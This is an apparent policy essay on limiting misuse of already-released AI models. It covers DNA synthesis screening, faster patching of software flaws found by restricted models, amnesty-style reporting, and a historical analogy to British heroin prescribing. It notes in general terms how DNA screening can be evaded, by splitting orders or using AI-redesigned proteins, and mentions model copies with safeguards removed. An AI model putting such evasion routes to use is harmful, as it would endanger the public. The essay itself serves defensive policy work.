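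In Britain, by contrast, a committee under the physician Humphry Rolleston concluded in 1926 that doctors could properly give morphine or heroin to two groups of addicts: those undergoing gradual withdrawal, and those whom doctors had tried and failed to cure and who either became seriously ill without the drug or could lead a fairly normal life only with a small regular dose. Patients did not have to register by a deadline.

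In 1959 the Home Office knew of 454 addicts, about one person in 115,000. The American narcotics commissioner estimated that one American in 3,000 was addicted in the mid-1950s. The British figure was certainly too low, because officials relied heavily on police checks of pharmacies, which Hallam (2016) describes in *Script Doctors and Vicious Addicts* as often ineffective. But the true number would have had to be almost forty times the official figure to explain the whole difference.

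The American sociologist Alfred Lindesmith argued that British prescribing had prevented a drug subculture from forming. The British criminologist David Downes thought this reversed cause and effect, and called the policy "masterly inactivity in the face of a non-existent problem". The order of events favours Downes. Rolleston's committee already believed there were few addicts when it recommended prescribing. A later committee recalled in *Drug addiction in the United Kingdom* (1965) that it had first decided against registering addicts because there were so few of them.

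The number of known heroin addicts rose from 68 in 1959 to 342 in 1964 under the same policy. The 1965 committee blamed a very few doctors for prescribing far too much. One of them had prescribed almost 600,000 heroin tablets in 1962. The criminologist Philip Bean argues instead that the system did not suit a new kind of user who had appeared. Hallam found networks of users and obliging doctors in London as early as the 1930s, so neither the users nor the doctors were entirely new. Historians cannot check the official counts from those years because the Addicts Index was destroyed by mistake in the 1990s.

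From 1968, Britain allowed only specially licensed doctors, most of them in hospital clinics, to prescribe heroin to addicts. This tightened control over a few suppliers while still allowing new patients. Prescribing probably did not cause the country's low addiction rate, but it spared many addicts from depending on dealers. Prescribing works only if doctors can judge how much a patient actually takes and will refuse to supply more.

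### Screening orders for DNA

A person who wants to make a dangerous virus may need synthetic DNA, whichever AI model gave the advice. Specialist companies make DNA from a sequence the customer sends them. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* explains that these companies screen orders by comparing the sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins and checking whether the customer seems suspicious. They then fill, delay or refuse the order.

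American screening of synthetic DNA orders began as voluntary guidance in 2010. A 2024 framework made it a condition of federal research funding, but a presidential order in May 2025 called for the framework to be revised or replaced. That did not happen until 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the new rules. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the chemical units of DNA and RNA, using a system verified by NIST, the federal standards institute. They must also check who is buying, report suspicious orders to the authorities and keep records for at least eight years. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years.

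The policy takes full effect only in October 2027, and it does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. Suppliers that serve only those customers therefore have no duty to screen and little reason to pay for it. Many large companies screen voluntarily, but others do not. Two bills in Congress, neither of which is law, could extend screening beyond federally funded buyers. The Senate version would require all gene synthesis providers to check both orders and customers, according to *Cotton, Klobuchar Introduce Bill to Establish Federal Biotech Security Framework* (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, 2026). About a third of the world's suppliers are in China, outside the American policy. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand have their own initiatives, which *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) compares with the American effort.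 Hopkins expects foreign suppliers to adopt screening mainly to sell to American customers.

The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA inside a laboratory. New ones may run only jobs that a verified screening system has authorised, apart from limited offline use. The rule does not apply to machines that legacy users already have, as 王 (2026) reports in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, drawing on an article in the journal *Science*. The policy encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy-backs but does not require them. A buy-back makes more sense here than it would for model weights, because a laboratory that sells its machine back cannot keep a copy.

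The protection that screening gives depends on what an attacker knows about the suppliers. The funder Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). If 80% of suppliers screen and each of those catches 90% of dangerous orders, an attacker who picks a supplier at random has a 72% chance of being caught. But an attacker who knows which suppliers don't screen can avoid screening entirely by ordering from one of them. Sentinel Bio therefore also wants policies and public disclosures to leave attackers uncertain about who screens.

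Screening can fail even at a careful supplier. The biologist Kevin Esvelt warns that someone could divide an order into short pieces and spread them among several companies, none of which would see the whole. To catch this, suppliers would have to share information about their customers. In October 2025 researchers also showed in computer tests that some AI-redesigned proteins could get past screening software, though they did not show that the designs would be dangerous. Screening companies shipped fixes before the researchers published, according to the Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. NIST must keep the American standards up to date, but its duties under the policy depend on funding that Congress may not provide.

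### Repairing the targets first

Screening has no close equivalent in hacking, where an attacker may need little more than a computer and a network connection. The alternative is to strengthen the systems an attacker would target. Repairing a flaw in a widely used program protects everyone who installs the repair, whoever the attacker is and however they got their model. This is the main reason for giving defenders a restricted model before the public gets it.

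Project Glasswing found flaws quickly. By May 2026 the internet company Cloudflare had found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious, and Mozilla had found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox. Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain. Far fewer flaws reached each later stage.

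| Open-source scan, to 22 May 2026 | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws of any severity | 23,019 |
| Rated serious by the model | 6,202 |
| Of those, checked by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as both real and serious | 1,094 |
| Serious flaws reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Serious flaws patched | 75 |

Only 14% of the serious flaws Anthropic had reported were patched. Anthropic said that many reports were recent and that it had probably missed some repairs. It also acknowledged that maintainers were overloaded and that some had asked it to slow down.

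Anthropic reported that serious flaws take an average of two weeks to patch. That average probably covers only flaws that have already been patched. If so, it is too low, because a flaw that has been open for three months is not counted until it is patched. Users then need time to install the patch, so researchers by convention keep a flaw's details private for 90 days after discovery, or for about 45 days after a patch appears.

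The situation had improved only slightly by September. Writing for VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, Patrick Garrity (2026) examined Anthropic's public ledger in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. Anthropic had 26,153 findings by then, but fewer than a tenth had reached a maintainer. The ledger listed 202 as fixed and another 2,096 as reported but not confirmed as fixed. Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 as fixed, and Garrity could not reconcile the two figures. At the pace of the first five months, maintainers would need roughly two to four years to clear the reports they already had, depending on which figure is right.

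Many of those flaws may not be urgent. Of the flaws that both the model and the maintainers had rated, the model rated 91.5% as serious and the maintainers 51.3%. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) objected in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that Anthropic was asking outsiders to trust its figures without details. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold details of unpatched flaws, but that does not explain why its counts of repaired flaws differ.

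Companies that own their code can move much faster. In three weeks, business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws, mostly in their own programs. This suggests that there are often too few people with the time and authority to make repairs. Funding maintainers may therefore achieve more than giving another fifty organisations access to a restricted model. In April, OpenAI committed $10 million in API credits to security teams. The credits help with the cost of using models but do not pay volunteers to review patches. OpenAI's announcement did not include a count of flaws found or repaired.

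This approach works only if officials know which systems matter most, and if software makers and everyone who installs their updates cooperate. It fails where nobody still maintains the software. In biology, the equivalent work includes vaccines and hospital preparations. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins University, wants more funding for this work because it helps against natural epidemics as well as deliberate ones.

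### A safe way to come forward

An authority can also reopen its register, as Taiwan did in 1929, or let people report past access without registering. Both measures work best when people benefit from reporting, what they report cannot be used against them, and staying hidden is becoming riskier.

The American tax authority met these conditions in 2009, when it offered reduced penalties to people with undeclared foreign bank accounts. Prosecutors were forcing the Swiss bank UBS to hand over names of American clients, so account holders had good reason to fear discovery. The main penalty also rose with each new round, from 20% of the highest balance in 2009 to 25% in 2011 and 27.5% in 2012. About 56,000 people had come forward by the time the programme closed in 2018. The number coming forward each year peaked at about 18,000 in 2011 and fell to 600 by 2017.

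If people expect an amnesty to be repeated on the same terms, they have a reason to wait. Suppose registering costs a holder $300 in fees and lost privacy. Waiting a year carries a 2% risk of a $5,000 fine, or $100 on average, and there is a 40% chance that a court will strike the rule down before the year ends. If the holder can still register next year for $300, waiting costs $100 plus 60% of $300, or $280, which is slightly less than registering now. A $50 surcharge for registering next year raises the cost of waiting to $310, so the holder does better to register now. Holders must believe that the surcharge will be applied, and it should not be so large that latecomers give up on registering.

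In American aviation, one agency receives safety reports and another punishes violations. Pilots can report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, even if the aviation regulator learns of it in another way. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

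A similar channel for AI could accept reports from a contractor who shared an access key, or a company that finds an unauthorised copy of a model's weights on its servers. The most useful information would be how the access happened, so that the provider could close the route. Those who report should be protected only if they stop using the access, and not for attacks they have already carried out with it. Otherwise a criminal could use the model for an attack and then report the access to gain protection.

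### One model, already downloaded

Suppose a developer has published the weights of a model that is good at hacking and gives useful advice on biology. Ten thousand people have downloaded it, and nobody knows who most of them are. Each measure for people a licence does not reach needs different information and help.

| Measure | What the authority must know | Whose help it needs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
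| Lawful supply | Who has a legitimate use | Providers of hosted models | Users keep their copies |
| DNA screening | Which sequences are dangerous | DNA suppliers and machine makers | One supplier does not screen |
| Stronger targets | Which systems matter most | Software makers and their users | Repairs come too slowly |
| Safe reporting | What would make holders come forward | The holders themselves | Only harmless holders report |

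Lawful supply is a weaker measure here than it was with morphine, because an addict has to come back for each dose, whereas somebody with a model's weights can keep using them without returning to a supplier. A provider could still attract security testers by offering a newer hosted model with fewer refusals, and would then have a log of how they used it. But the testers could still use their downloaded copy for anything they did not want logged.

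Safe reporting would mostly bring in universities and companies. Suppose 6,000 of the 10,000 holders come forward, and ten people who intend serious harm do not. Police would then be looking for those ten among 4,000 holders instead of 10,000, which helps little if they cannot identify the 4,000. The reports would be more useful if they revealed who was distributing copies with the safeguards removed.

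DNA screening and software repairs work against all ten, even if nobody has identified them. For hacking, the most useful thing an authority can do is help maintainers repair flaws faster, starting with programs that hospitals and utilities depend on. For biology, it should require every DNA supplier to screen orders, including suppliers whose customers receive no public money, and buy back older DNA synthesis machines that cannot block an order.
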